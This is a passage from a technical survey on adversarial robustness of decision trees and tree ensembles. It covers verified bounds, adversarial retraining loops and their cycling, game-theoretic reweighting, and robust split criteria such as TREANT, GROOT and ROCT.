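When exact search takes too long, a verified lower bound can support a robustness claim. The simplest bound adds the values of the most harmful reachable leaf in each tree, even if no single input reaches all of those leaves. In the two-tree example with ε = 0.25, this gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, while the highest possible score is 2.5. If such a total still has the correct sign, the model is certainly robust at that input. Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by merging small groups of trees and listing the leaf combinations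 possible within each group. Merging both trees in the example gives exactly 2.5.

They compared their bound with exact search and with the attack of Cheng and colleagues. The table shows the average distance to the nearest adversarial example under the box budget, for standard boosted models with features scaled from 0 to 1. For MNIST and HIGGS, the exact averages cover 50 examples instead of 500.

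| Dataset | Found by the attack | Exact | Verified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| HIGGS | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 |
| Webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 |

On the webspam model, the attack overestimated the distance by a factor of about 36, while the verified bound was about a third too low. Computing the bound took 0.4 seconds per example on webspam and 1.3 seconds on HIGGS, where exact search took more than an hour.

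## Retraining on adversarial examples: when the loop stops and what it achieves

The simplest way to harden a decision tree is to search for adversarial examples, add them to the training data with their correct labels, and grow the tree again. This doesn't require gradients, because the search can work without them and every learning algorithm can use labeled examples. But each regrown tree can have new weaknesses, so the cycle of attacking and retraining could in principle go on forever.

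### Adding attacks until none is new

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, analysed a version of this loop that they call RAD, for retraining with adversarial examples. They had spam filters and similar systems in mind, where only malicious examples change. A spammer rewrites emails to get past the filter, but honest senders have no reason to. The attack oracle takes the current model and a malicious example and returns the version the attacker would send, or the original if no change is worthwhile. The loop has four steps:

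1. Train a model on the current data.
2. Run the attack oracle on every malicious example in the original training set.
3. Add each returned input to the data, labelled as malicious, unless it is already there.
4. Stop if step 3 added nothing. Otherwise return to step 1.

The loop must stop if the oracle can return only finitely many inputs. Suppose there are *B* malicious examples, and the oracle can return at most *k* different inputs for each of them, whatever model it attacks. Every round except the last adds at least one of these *Bk* inputs, and the loop never removes or repeats one, so the loop ends within *Bk* + 1 rounds. The proof assumes nothing about the model or the loss, so it holds even if they have jumps. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the loop ended after 5 to 20 rounds.

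When the loop stops, the training data already contain every attack the oracle can make on the final model. Write ℓ(*z*) for the final model's loss at an input *z*, *a<sub>i</sub>* for the oracle's attack on malicious example *i*, and *N<sub>i</sub>* for the attacks on that example that the loop has added. Each *a<sub>i</sub>* is either the original *x<sub>i</sub>* or a member of *N<sub>i</sub>*. Since no loss is negative,

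$$\sum_{\text{honest}} \ell(x_i) + \sum_{\text{malicious}} \ell(a_i) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{honest}} \ell(x_i) + \sum_{\text{malicious}} \Big(\ell(x_i) + \sum_{z\in N_i}\ell(z)\Big)$$

The left side is the final model's total loss under attack, and the right side is its ordinary loss on the enlarged training set, which the trainer can measure directly. Li and colleagues use this inequality to show that retraining minimises an upper bound on the lowest loss any model could achieve under attack. Their result requires a learning algorithm that actually minimises its training loss, but the inequality holds without this condition, so it also applies to a greedily grown tree.

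A training loss near zero therefore means that the oracle cannot fool the model on the training examples. We can conclude little from a high training loss, because the right side of the bound includes every attack from every earlier round, even those that no longer threaten the model. Li and colleagues warn that removing or reweighting old attacks, for example to restore the original balance between spam and honest mail, voids the guarantee.

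More seriously, the bound covers only the attacks the oracle finds, and an attacker who searches better can cause a higher loss. With PGD as the oracle, which never moves from the original input on a tree, RAD would stop after one round and "certify" an ordinary tree. Exact search avoids this problem but is too slow for large ensembles.

Li and colleagues search for the best attack approximately, changing one randomly chosen feature at a time to the attacker's advantage and restarting from several random points. If the probability that a search misses the best attack is known, they can loosen the bound to allow for misses. With 1,000 malicious examples and a 1% chance of a miss on each, allowing for about 19 extra mistakes gives a bound that holds with 95% probability. For trees, the chance of a miss is hard to know, because a harmful cell can be so narrow that random restarts almost never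 find it.

In practice, RAD did well on the models Li and colleagues tried. On emails described by 30 yes-or-no features, it nearly matched a method that uses integer programming to minimise the loss under attack directly. That method cannot handle many more features, while RAD ran on 2,000. The experiments covered logistic regression, support vector machines, naive Bayes and neural networks, but no trees.

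### Why a tree can keep the loop running

Trees don't automatically meet the condition that the oracle has finitely many possible outputs. One fixed tree has finitely many cells, but each retraining can create new cells. Standard algorithms put thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the training data, so when an attack adds a new value to the data, it allows a new threshold, which allows a new attack.

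Two training points are enough to make the retraining loop run forever in exact arithmetic. Suppose an honest example has the value 0 and a fraudulent one has the value 0.6. The attacker can lower the fraudulent value by up to 0.6 and makes the smallest change that works. Inputs equal to the threshold go left, to the "honest" leaf. The first tree splits at 0.3, so the attacker moves the fraudulent example to 0.3. The next tree splits halfway between 0 and 0.3, at 0.15, and the attacker moves the example there. The threshold keeps halving, to 0.075, 0.0375 and so on, and a new attack succeeds each time. On a computer, rounding ends the loop after about a thousand iterations, with a tree no more robust than the first.

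No threshold could have protected this tree, because the attacker can turn the fraudulent example into an exact copy of the honest one. RAD keeps adding points when it should stop and leave the trainer with a high training loss.

Fixing the possible thresholds in advance restores the guarantee. Some boosting libraries, such as LightGBM, sort feature values into histogram bins to speed up training, as Chen and colleagues note. If the trainer sets the bin edges before the first round and allows splits only at those edges, every tree it can grow is constant on each box in the same finite set. The oracle must also return the same representative point whenever it chooses a given box for a given example. In the example above, with edges at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, only six boxes lie between 0 and 0.6, so RAD can add at most six attacks before it stops.

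Both conditions are necessary. If the library recomputes its bins on the enlarged data, new thresholds appear. If the attack is random, like Square Attack, it can keep returning different points from the same box, and RAD will treat each as new.

The guarantee gives no useful limit on how long the loop takes. Ten features with 16 bins each give about 1.1 trillion boxes, and in theory the loop could visit all of them for every example. Coarser bins reduce that number, but they also leave fewer places to put a threshold, and sometimes a threshold is safe only in a narrow gap between the two classes.

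### Ten points that make retraining cycle

Finitely many possible attacks do not guarantee that the loop stops if the trainer discards old ones. Take ten examples, five labelled +1 and five labelled −1. Feature 1 equals 0.1 times the label. Feature 2 is +1 or −1 and matches the label in all but one example in each class. The budget ε is 0.2, so the attacker can move feature 1 from 0.1 to −0.1 or back, but cannot change the sign of feature 2. The model is a tree with one split.

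On clean data, feature 1 predicts all ten labels, so the tree splits on it at 0 and predicts +1 above 0. The attacker flips feature 1 in every example and fools the tree every time. If the trainer grows the next tree only on these attacked examples, feature 1 again predicts all ten labels, but in reverse, so the new tree splits on it at 0 and predicts +1 below 0. This tree gets all the original examples wrong, so the attacker leaves them unchanged. The third tree is then trained on the original data and is the same as the first.

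| Training data | Split the tree chooses | Accuracy on its training data | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten examples | Feature 1, +1 above zero | 100% | 0% |
| Latest attacks only, round 2 | Feature 1, +1 below zero | 100% | 0% |
| Latest attacks only, round 3 | Feature 1, +1 above zero | 100% | 0% |
| All examples so far, round 2 | Feature 2, +1 above zero | 80% | 80% |

The loop alternates indefinitely between the only two possible sets of attacks. Training accuracy is perfect in every round, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the cycle.

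If the trainer keeps the original examples and adds the attacks, feature 1 becomes useless because each of its two values occurs equally often with each label among the 20 examples. Feature 2 still predicts the correct label for 16 of the 20, so the tree splits on it. The attacker can't change that feature enough to change the tree's prediction, so the oracle finds no new adversarial examples and the loop stops. No one-split tree has a higher worst-case accuracy on these data.

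The example also shows how loose the bound can be. The final tree makes four mistakes on its training data but only two when the original ten examples are attacked, because each of the two exceptions appears twice in the training data. Likewise, an example that the loop has attacked in five different ways counts six times in training. Li and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered data from this extra weight.

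### Linear models can cycle too

The two trees in the cycle are exact opposites, with nothing between them, but retraining can also cycle in models without such jumps. Balcan and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier, whose score changes continuously with both the input and the weights. Their trainer minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y* × score), plus a penalty on large weights. The loss is convex, and a simple formula based on the signs of the weights gives the worst attack exactly.

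Suppose a feature averages μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1. Balcan and colleagues call it non-robust if μ is no larger than ε. When the feature's weight is positive, the attack lowers its average in class +1 to μ − ε, which is zero or negative. A model fully trained on the attacked data gives the feature a zero or negative weight, the attacker reverses direction, and the next model reverses the weight again. The weights can settle only if they shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that they don't if there are enough non-robust features, each with ε more than twice its μ, and the penalty is strong enough. Many weak features together predict the labels of the attacked data so well that training keeps giving them weight.

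Their synthetic experiment is a larger version of the ten-point example. One robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 others averaged 0.01 in the direction of the label. The attack budget was 0.02. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. When they instead put the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimised that loss directly, accuracy was 70% with and without an attack.

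The two methods use the same attack but differ in whether it changes while the weights change. Minimising the worst-case loss accounts for the attacker's response throughout, whereas alternating training optimises fully against an attack that will soon be obsolete. In an experiment on telling handwritten 0s from 1s, Balcan and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps between attacks. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. Alternating training lost 10 percentage points of robust accuracy when a second step was added, and almost 20 in total with a third.

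This helps explain why neural networks, which take a small step after each attack, usually avoid the problem. Growing a new tree on the latest attacks instead fits the model completely to one fixed set of inputs.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that their game has an equilibrium, a pair of attack and classifier in which neither side gains by changing alone. The equilibrium classifier puts no weight on non-robust features. The attack shifts each of those features by its average, so the feature no longer carries information about the label. In the ten-point example, the equivalent attack sets feature 1 to 0 at every point. A tree grown on those data has to use feature 2, and the attacker then has no better move. Training on the strongest attack against the current model can therefore work less well than training on an attack that only makes the non-robust feature uninformative.

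### Weighting every allowed change

Another way to avoid cycling is to train on all the allowed changes from the start and adjust their weights. Feige, Mansour and Schapire proposed such a method in 2015, and *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) extended it to more kinds of prediction. The attacker can choose from at most *k* versions of each example, which all start with equal weight. In each round, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error, and the method then raises the weights of the versions that this model gets wrong. After *T* rounds, the final classifier picks one of the *T* models at random for each prediction.

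*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes this as solving a finite zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. Let *v* be the lowest worst-case error on the training data that any random choice among models can guarantee. In each round, some model has a weighted error of at most *v*, whatever the weights are, and the learner finds it. The reweighting ensures that, averaged over all rounds, the attacker does almost as well as by choosing the single best version of each example in hindsight. This is called having no regret. With a suitable step size, the shortfall is at most √(ln *k*/(2*T*)), so

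$$\text{worst-case error of the mixture} \;\le\; v + \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2T}}$$

With 100 versions of each example, about 920 rounds bring the error within 0.05 of *v*. The argument depends only on the number of mistakes, so it holds whether or not nearby inputs get similar outputs.

The method solves the ten-point example in the first round. Each point has two versions, the original and the flipped one, each with half the point's weight. Feature 1 is then right half the time and feature 2 is right 80% of the time, so the learner chooses feature 2. It keeps choosing feature 2 in later rounds because the two versions of each point always have equal weights.

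The random choice works only if the attacker has to pick an input before the classifier draws its model. An attacker who knows which model was drawn can target that model alone. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) removes this condition by combining the models in a majority vote, which the attacker may know in full.

Their method lists all allowed versions of all training examples and runs a boosting algorithm on the list. Each round trains a model on a weighted sample and repeats the training until the weighted error is at most 1/3. It then lowers the weights of the versions the model gets right, so that the rest count for more in later rounds. If the list has *M* entries, 112 ln *M* rounds (1,032 for 10,000 entries) are enough to ensure that at least five ninths of the models are right on each entry, so their majority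 vote makes no mistakes on the list. A second layer of boosting extends the guarantee to new examples. The total number of calls to the learner grows with the square of the logarithm of *k*, and Montasser and colleagues prove that some problems need at least log *k* calls.

They also improved the statistical analysis. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* notes that the 2015 analysis covered only finite sets of models. (Trees with fixed bins and a depth limit form such a set.) Attias and colleagues extended it to infinite sets, but their bound on the number of training examples grows in proportion to *k* log *k*, while the bound of Montasser and colleagues doesn't depend on *k*.

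For trees, the obstacles are practical. The number of rounds grows slowly with *k*, but the training data grows in proportion to *k*. If an attacker can reach three bins on each of ten features, every example has 59,049 versions. About 2,200 rounds would then bring the mixture within 0.05 of *v*, but each round would have to train on all 59,049 versions of every example.

The other obstacle is the learner. The random mixture needs a learner that finds the lowest weighted error, and the majority vote needs one whose weighted error is always below 1/3. For one-split trees, trying every feature and threshold finds the lowest error. Greedy algorithms for deeper trees don't guarantee this. Suppose the label depends on whether two yes-or-no features agree, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either feature leaves both groups evenly mixed, so an algorithm that stops when no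 split helps returns a single leaf with an error of 50%, even though a tree of depth two would make no mistakes.

A trainer can still use greedy trees and check each tree's weighted error afterwards. If the error was at most 1/3 for every tree in the run, the guarantee for the training list holds, whatever algorithm grew the trees.

The majority vote also requires a target model that makes no mistakes under attack, and no one-split tree meets this requirement on the ten points. As boosting shifts weight to the two exceptions, their share of the weight rises from 20% to more than a third. Every one-split tree then has an error above 1/3, and the method cannot continue. The random mixture doesn't need such a model and settles at *v* = 0.2.

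Montasser and colleagues show that using an online learner with a fixed mistake limit removes the dependence on *k*. Such a learner updates its model after each mistake and never exceeds the limit, whatever order the examples arrive in. If an attack oracle supplies the mistakes, the loop must end once the learner reaches its limit. Ordinary thresholds on a continuous feature have no such limit, because an attacker can always choose another point between the last two, much as in the halving example.

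With fixed bins, the limit can be small. For example, ten features with 15 possible thresholds each and two orientations give 300 one-split trees. If the model is a majority vote of all the trees that have made no mistake so far, every successful attack rules out at least half of those trees. At most eight attacks can therefore succeed, provided that one of the 300 trees is perfectly robust.

### Adversarial boosting

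Kantchelian and colleagues built retraining into gradient boosting, again for handwritten 2s and 6s. In each of 1,000 rounds, they attacked all 11,876 training images with symbolic prediction, their fast search for changes to single features. The attack could alter up to 28 of the 784 pixels, too few to make a 2 look like a 6. They fitted the next tree to the original and attacked images, then discarded the attacked images and made new ones. They generated more than 11 million attacked images in total but never trained on more than 24,000 images at once.

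The hardened model needed deeper trees, with up to six questions instead of four, to reach an acceptable error. It then misclassified 0.20% of the test images, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary model, a difference of one image. An attacker had to change more pixels to fool it than to fool any other model in the comparison, including the previous best, a support vector machine. But when Kantchelian and colleagues measured the size of the changes instead of the number of pixels, the hardened model was less robust than the ordinary one, whether they used the sum of the changes (ℓ1), the straight-line distance (ℓ2) or the largest single change (ℓ∞).

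The losses are more certain than the gain. The solver couldn't finish on the hardened model, so the researchers reported the best attack it had found after an hour. A better attack may exist, so the model's robustness could be lower than reported under every measure. The gain in pixels may therefore be smaller than reported, but the losses are at least as large as reported.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem may lie in the early trees. Boosting builds these trees before it has seen many attacks, and they remain in the final model. An adversarial example made in round 900 can influence only the last hundred trees. A neural network doesn't have this problem because every new attack can change all of its weights.

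As evidence, Chen and colleagues point to their own method, which chooses robust splits from the first tree on. With the same number of trees and the same depth, it raised the smallest per-pixel change that fools the model from an average of 0.064 to 0.315, measured by exact search. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Kantchelian and colleagues trained against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount, while Chen and colleagues both trained and tested against small changes to every pixel. A model that learns to rely on many pixels, so that no small group decides the result, can become easier to fool with tiny changes everywhere. Separating the two explanations would require running adversarial boosting against small changes to every pixel.

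### Retraining once

Many experiments on trees retrain only once instead of looping. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) did this with random forests in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. Their attack is a genetic search that keeps each example realistic. For instance, a loan's monthly instalment has to agree with its amount, interest rate and term. They added successful attacks on the training data to the training set, retrained each forest, and attacked it again with four times the budget used in training.

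| Data | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 41.5% | 3.9% |
| Phishing addresses | 31.9% | 22.1% |
| Malware | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Botnet traffic | 5.4% | 4.7% |

One round of retraining almost eliminated successful attacks on the loan model but barely reduced them on the malware model. Such differences are hard to predict, because a single retraining doesn't satisfy RAD's stopping rule. The new forest has new thresholds, and the procedure doesn't limit how an attacker can exploit them. Simonetto and colleagues found a defence that worked better on malware. They added features computed from pairs of existing ones, which an attacker must keep consistent with the originals, and the attack success rate fell to 28.5%.

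In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev reported similar experiments with Square Attack, the random search that had exposed how fragile their tree models were. They attacked training examples with the full budget of 0.3 standard deviations per feature, added enough of the perturbed examples to make the training set a quarter larger, and retrained once. As before, they averaged accuracy over budgets from zero to 0.3.

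The boosted phishing detector gained most. Its average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its accuracy on clean data fell by only 0.001. On network traffic, the random forest improved from 0.184 to 0.340 and the boosted model gained 0.075. The boosted traffic model also gained 0.081 under HopSkipJump, an attack it hadn't trained on, so it had learned more than how to resist one attack. The forest's result under HopSkipJump didn't change.

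These averages don't show how vulnerable the traffic forest remained. Before retraining, its accuracy was close to zero for budgets above about 0.17. Afterwards, it was 32% at that budget and 7% at the full budget of 0.3. Square Attack had only 150 queries per example, so these figures may be too high.

Retraining made one model worse, the random forest for phishing, which had started as the most robust of the four. Its average accuracy under Square Attack fell from 0.769 to 0.720, and its accuracy under the other two attacks fell slightly. Part of the drop may be noise, since an earlier measurement of the same undefended forest gave 0.793. Rajhans and Khawarev think full-budget attacks were too strong as training data for a forest that already withstood moderate ones. They recommend choosing the training budget by cross-validation, which compares several budgets on data held back from training.

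## Choosing splits by their worst-case score

Retraining repairs a tree after an attack has exposed its weak thresholds. A tree-building algorithm can instead avoid many weak thresholds by scoring each candidate split on how well it would separate the classes in the worst case, after an attacker had moved the training points. The trainer then grows the tree once, rather than repeatedly attacking and retraining. Chen and colleagues developed this approach for any splitting score, and later methods differ mainly in how they compute the worst case.

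### Points that can cross a threshold

A split tests one feature, so an attacker can change its outcome only by changing that feature. If the threshold is *b* and the attacker can change the feature by at most ε, the attacker can put any example whose value lies between *b* − ε and *b* + ε on either side. These examples form the ambiguity set. The attacker cannot move any other example across the threshold.

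The worst-case score of a split is the lowest score the attacker can produce by choosing a side for each ambiguous example. The algorithm picks the feature *j* and threshold *b* for which this score is highest:

$$\max_{j,\,b}\;\min_{\text{sides of ambiguous examples}} S(\text{left},\ \text{right})$$

A dataset contains five honest payments of 38, 42, 44, 46 and 48 euros, and five fraudulent ones of 52, 54, 56, 58 and 62 euros. It also includes whether each account is new. An attacker can change any amount by up to 10 euros but cannot change whether the account is new. Four of the fraudulent payments and two of the honest ones come from new accounts.

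A threshold of 50 euros separates the classes perfectly, so its Gini impurity is 0. But eight of the ten amounts lie between 40 and 60 euros, and the attacker can move any of these across the threshold. Only the payments of 38 and 62 euros must stay on their own side. If all eight switch sides, the classes are still mostly separated, with the labels reversed, and the impurity is only 0.32. The attacker does more damage by mixing the classes evenly, with three payments of each class on the left and two of each on the right. This raises the impurity to 0.5, the same as without a split. Every other threshold on the amount also has a worst-case impurity of 0.5.

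| Split | Impurity without attack | Worst-case impurity | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, at 50 euros | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 20% |
| New account or not | 0.417 | 0.417 | 70% | 70% |

An ordinary algorithm splits on the amount, while a robust one splits on the account. The accuracy under attack assumes that the leaf labels are already fixed, so the attacker does best by moving all eight payments across the split. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar set of ten points, where one split's accuracy falls from 80% to 0% under attack and another's stays at 70%.

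### From an integer program to four cases

Eight ambiguous examples can be assigned to the two sides of a split in 256 ways, and a hundred can be assigned in about 10^30. Chen and colleagues write the search for the worst assignment as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per ambiguous example. Such programs are NP-hard in general, and the algorithm would have to solve one for every candidate threshold at every node.

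The problem is much easier for Gini impurity and for information gain, a similar score based on entropy, because both depend only on how many examples of each class are on each side. In the payments example, that leaves 25 combinations. Chen and colleagues prove that the attacker lowers either score by bringing the share of honest examples that fall on the left closer to the share of fraudulent examples that do. When the two shares are equal, the side gives no information about the class. One pass over the ambiguous examples is enough to find the assignment that brings the shares closest together.

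In gradient boosting, each example has its own first and second derivatives, so two fraudulent payments are no longer interchangeable. For this case, Chen and colleagues compute XGBoost's gain for only four assignments and keep the lowest:

- Every example stays where it is.
- All ambiguous examples go left.
- All ambiguous examples go right.
- All ambiguous examples switch sides.

This adds little computation, but it can miss the worst case. For the 50-euro threshold, the four impurities are 0, 0.444, 0.444 and 0.32, so the rule reports 0.444 instead of 0.5. Here it still picks the account split, which scores 0.417. Suppose, however, that only three of the fraudulent payments came from new accounts. The account split would then have an impurity of 0.48 and an accuracy of 60%. The exact score would still prefer it, but the four-case rule would choose the amount, whose accuracy under attack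 is 20%. (XGBoost's gain ranks these splits in the same order in the first tree, with squared error and no penalties.)

### Gains in robustness and losses in accuracy

Chen and colleagues measured the average change per feature needed to fool a model, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. On MNIST, robust splitting raised this average from 0.072 to 0.373 for a boosted model with 200 trees, and accuracy stayed at 98.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the average rose from 0.049 to 0.156, again with no change in accuracy.

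On other datasets, the distance rose less and accuracy fell more. On HIGGS, the distance rose from 0.014 to 0.022, while accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%. On cod-rna, a genetics dataset, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. A likely reason is that most pixels in a handwritten digit are nearly black or nearly white, leaving a wide gap for a threshold. Physical measurements vary continuously, so almost any threshold has training points close to it.

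Most of these distances come from Cheng and colleagues' attack, which can miss closer adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues used exact search only on two-class models, such as the one that distinguishes 2s from 6s. For that task, the attack gave average distances of 0.168 for the ordinary model and 0.406 for the robust one, while the exact values, reported earlier, were 0.064 and 0.315. The attack overstated the robustness of both models but understated the improvement, which was almost fivefold.

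Robust splitting sometimes improves accuracy on clean data as well. On breast-cancer data, a single tree's accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.8%, and its exact average distance rose from 0.173 to 0.463. Chen and colleagues suggest that avoiding crowded thresholds also protects a tree against random noise in its training data. Limiting the depth of ordinary trees didn't make them as robust on MNIST, where ordinary ensembles were much less robust than robustly split ones at every depth tested.

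### When a later split opens a new attack

A worst-case score is calculated as if the attacker chose a side at one node. The real attacker sees the finished tree, and a split lower down can change which side is more harmful higher up. *TREANT*, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, introduced an algorithm that prevents such changes and replaced the four cases with an exact calculation.

For a given feature and threshold, let *u* and *v* be the values of the left and right leaves. TREANT chooses them by minimising

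$$\sum_{\text{always left}} \ell(u, y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{always right}} \ell(v, y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{ambiguous}} \max\{\ell(u, y),\ \ell(v, y)\}$$

where *y* is an example's label and ℓ is the loss. The maximum covers every possible attack on an ambiguous example, so there is no need to list assignments. If ℓ is convex, the whole sum is convex in *u* and *v*, for the reason given earlier for leaf values, and a numerical solver can find its minimum.

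Calzavara and colleagues work through an example with seven points and squared error. Two points, labelled −2 and −1, always go left, and four points, all labelled 2, always go right. The last point, labelled 0, normally goes left, but the attacker can push it right. Ordinary training gives leaf values of −1 and 2 and a loss of 2, which rises to 5 under attack. TREANT chooses −1.5 and 1.6, for a worst-case loss of 3.7. The attacker does best by pushing the point labelled 0 to the right, so TREANT passes it to the right-hand branch.

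Next, the algorithm splits the right-hand branch on a feature the attacker can't change. Without further precautions, the ambiguous point shares a new leaf with one of the points labelled 2, and that leaf gets the value 1. The attacker now does better by leaving the ambiguous point on the left, where its error is 2.25, compared with 1 on the right. The extra split therefore raises the total worst-case loss to 3.75.

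TREANT therefore adds a constraint for each ambiguous example, requiring the branch that was more harmful to it to stay at least as harmful as the other, so that the attacker never gains by switching branches. Calzavara and colleagues call this attack invariance. In the example, the ambiguous point's loss in the right-hand branch must stay at 2.25 or more. The new leaf gets the value 1.5, and the worst-case loss falls to 3.

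The attacker in TREANT follows rules under which each change uses part of a budget, like the loan applicant who adds working hours or misreports her occupation. In the credit-card experiments, for instance, the attacker could shorten a reported payment delay by a month, lower a bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars or raise a credit limit by 20,000, and each change used 10 units of the budget. When an attack moves an example into a branch, the algorithm records the least budget needed to do so and subtracts it from the budget available further down. This subtraction is valid only if no path tests a changeable feature twice, so TREANT forbids paths that do.

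The experiments measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the AUC under the strongest attack tested on each dataset, after training against the same budget.

| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues' trees | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
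| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Under weaker attacks, the methods' results were much closer, and adversarial boosting, which retrains on attacked examples in every round, was sometimes slightly ahead of TREANT. Part of TREANT's advantage over adversarial boosting may come from combining its trees in a random forest, since Calzavara and colleagues had found that ordinary forests resist these attacks better than ordinary boosted models.

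### A formula for the worst mix

TREANT's numerical solver makes it slow. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, kept the Gini score and found a formula for its worst case. Their algorithm, GROOT, allows the numbers of ambiguous examples sent left to be fractions. The impurity is then concave in these numbers, and its maxima lie on a straight line where both groups have the same class proportions.

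In the payments example, suppose the attacker sends *x* ambiguous fraudulent payments and *y* ambiguous honest ones to the left. The left group then holds *x* fraudulent and 1 + *y* honest payments, and the line is *x* = *y* + 1. Without an attack, *x* is 0 and *y* is 4. GROOT takes the point on the line nearest to (0, 4), which is (2.5, 1.5), and rounds it to whole numbers. Rounding up gives the even mix found above. In other cases, rounding can leave the score slightly below the true worst case.

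This calculation takes the same short time regardless of how many examples are ambiguous. The time to choose a split therefore grows like *n* log *n* with the number of examples *n*, as in an ordinary tree, while the exact search of Chen and colleagues grows like *n*². With 10,000 examples, *n*² is roughly 750 times larger than *n* log *n*. *Decision Tree Learning* (Vos, 2025) states that GROOT's criterion is equivalent to that exact search and that the four-case rule also takes time of order *n* log *n*. GROOT therefore computes the exact score about as fast as the four-case rule approximates it.

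GROOT also tries more thresholds than ordinary algorithms, which consider only those that separate two observed values. It does this because the ambiguity set changes when the threshold is ε above or below an observed value. For a value of 3.3 and a budget ε of 0.2, GROOT tests 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5. The user can set different limits for each feature and direction, and can specify that only one class can move. If only the fraudulent payments in the example can move, the worst-case impurity at 50 euros is 0.444 instead of 0.5, because the honest payments all stay on the left.

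Vos and Verwer compared single trees of depth four on 14 datasets, with an attack budget of 0.1 per feature. Average accuracy under attack was 55.9% for ordinary trees, 74.9% for the four-case rule, 76.6% for TREANT and 76.9% for GROOT. GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT. The four-case rule came much closer to TREANT here than in the experiments with attack rules, so its weakness seems to depend heavily on the attacker and the type of model.

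### Different costs for different features

Yizheng Chen and colleagues, a separate team, wanted robust trees for security data, where some features are much easier or cheaper to change than others. A spammer pays less to register new domain names than to rent new servers. Malware authors can easily add an unused library to a program, but removing one that the program needs is harder. The team's cost-aware method sorts changes into four cost levels and gives the attacker a larger range for lower-cost changes, with separate ranges for increases and decreases.

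The method finds the worst-case score by assigning the ambiguous examples one at a time, each to the side that makes the split score worse. This works for any splitting score, including XGBoost's gain. When the ten payments are taken in order of amount, the method ends with one payment of each class on the left and four of each on the right. The impurity is 0.5, so the greedy assignment here finds the true worst case, which the four-case rule misses.

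During training on four datasets, the greedy assignment found a worse case than the four-case rule for 88% to 99.7% of the splits considered. To isolate this improvement, the researchers also trained models with the same budget for every feature. On average, an attacker had to change features 1.25 times as much to fool boosted trees trained with the greedy assignment as to fool those trained with the four-case rule, and 1.7 times as much for random forests.

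The forest result partly reflects a model that had learned little. On ijcnn1, a dataset of engine misfires, the distance doubled, but the forest rarely predicted the rarer class. Its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 90.5% for always predicting the more common class, and its AUC was only 0.75.

The researchers then used the cost levels to detect spam links on Twitter. Under an exact attack that minimises cost, the total cost of evading their best model was 10.6 times that of evading an ordinary model. Giving the attacker wider ranges during training usually reduced accuracy and did not always make the model more robust, so the ranges need tuning.

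### What a greedy tree can miss

Tree growth always ends, because each node has finitely many candidate splits and a depth limit caps the number of nodes. These algorithms therefore don't need a convergence proof like those for gradient methods. But the finished tree may not be the most robust one. With the four-case rule or GROOT, a new split can raise the worst-case loss on the training data, as in the seven-point example. TREANT prevents this, apart from small numerical errors, but it can still stop far from the minimum.

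The standard example is XOR, described earlier, in which the class depends on whether two features agree and no first split helps a greedy algorithm. If equal numbers of points lie at the four combinations of 0.25 and 0.75, and ε is 0.1, the greedy algorithm misses a depth-two tree, with every threshold at 0.5, that is accurate and also robust, because each point is 0.25 from the nearest threshold.

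Vos and Verwer (2022) tested this case in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Neither GROOT nor TREANT found a good split. The paper's new method, ROCT, found the optimal tree because it chooses all the splits and leaf labels together.

### The whole tree as one optimisation problem

ROCT minimises the number of training examples that an attacker can get misclassified. An example counts as an error if it can reach any leaf with the wrong label:

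$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{t\,\in\,R_i(\theta)} \mathbf{1}[\,c_t \ne y_i\,]$$

Here θ is the whole tree, *R<sub>i</sub>*(θ) is the set of leaves that example *i* can reach within the budget, *c<sub>t</sub>* is the label of leaf *t*, and the bracket equals 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise.

The maximum in this formula is the inner maximisation of adversarial training, but it is equivalent to a logical "or" over a small number of leaves, so ROCT can write it as constraints in a single minimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which feature each node tests, whether each example can go left or right there, what label each leaf has, and whether each example counts as an error. An ambiguous example can go both left and right. The constraints count an example as an error if it can reach any leaf with the wrong label.

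A general-purpose solver then finds the tree. One version of ROCT uses mixed-integer programming, as in Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack. Another uses maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), which looks for an assignment that meets every compulsory logical condition and as many optional ones as possible. In ROCT, each optional condition is that a particular example is not an error.

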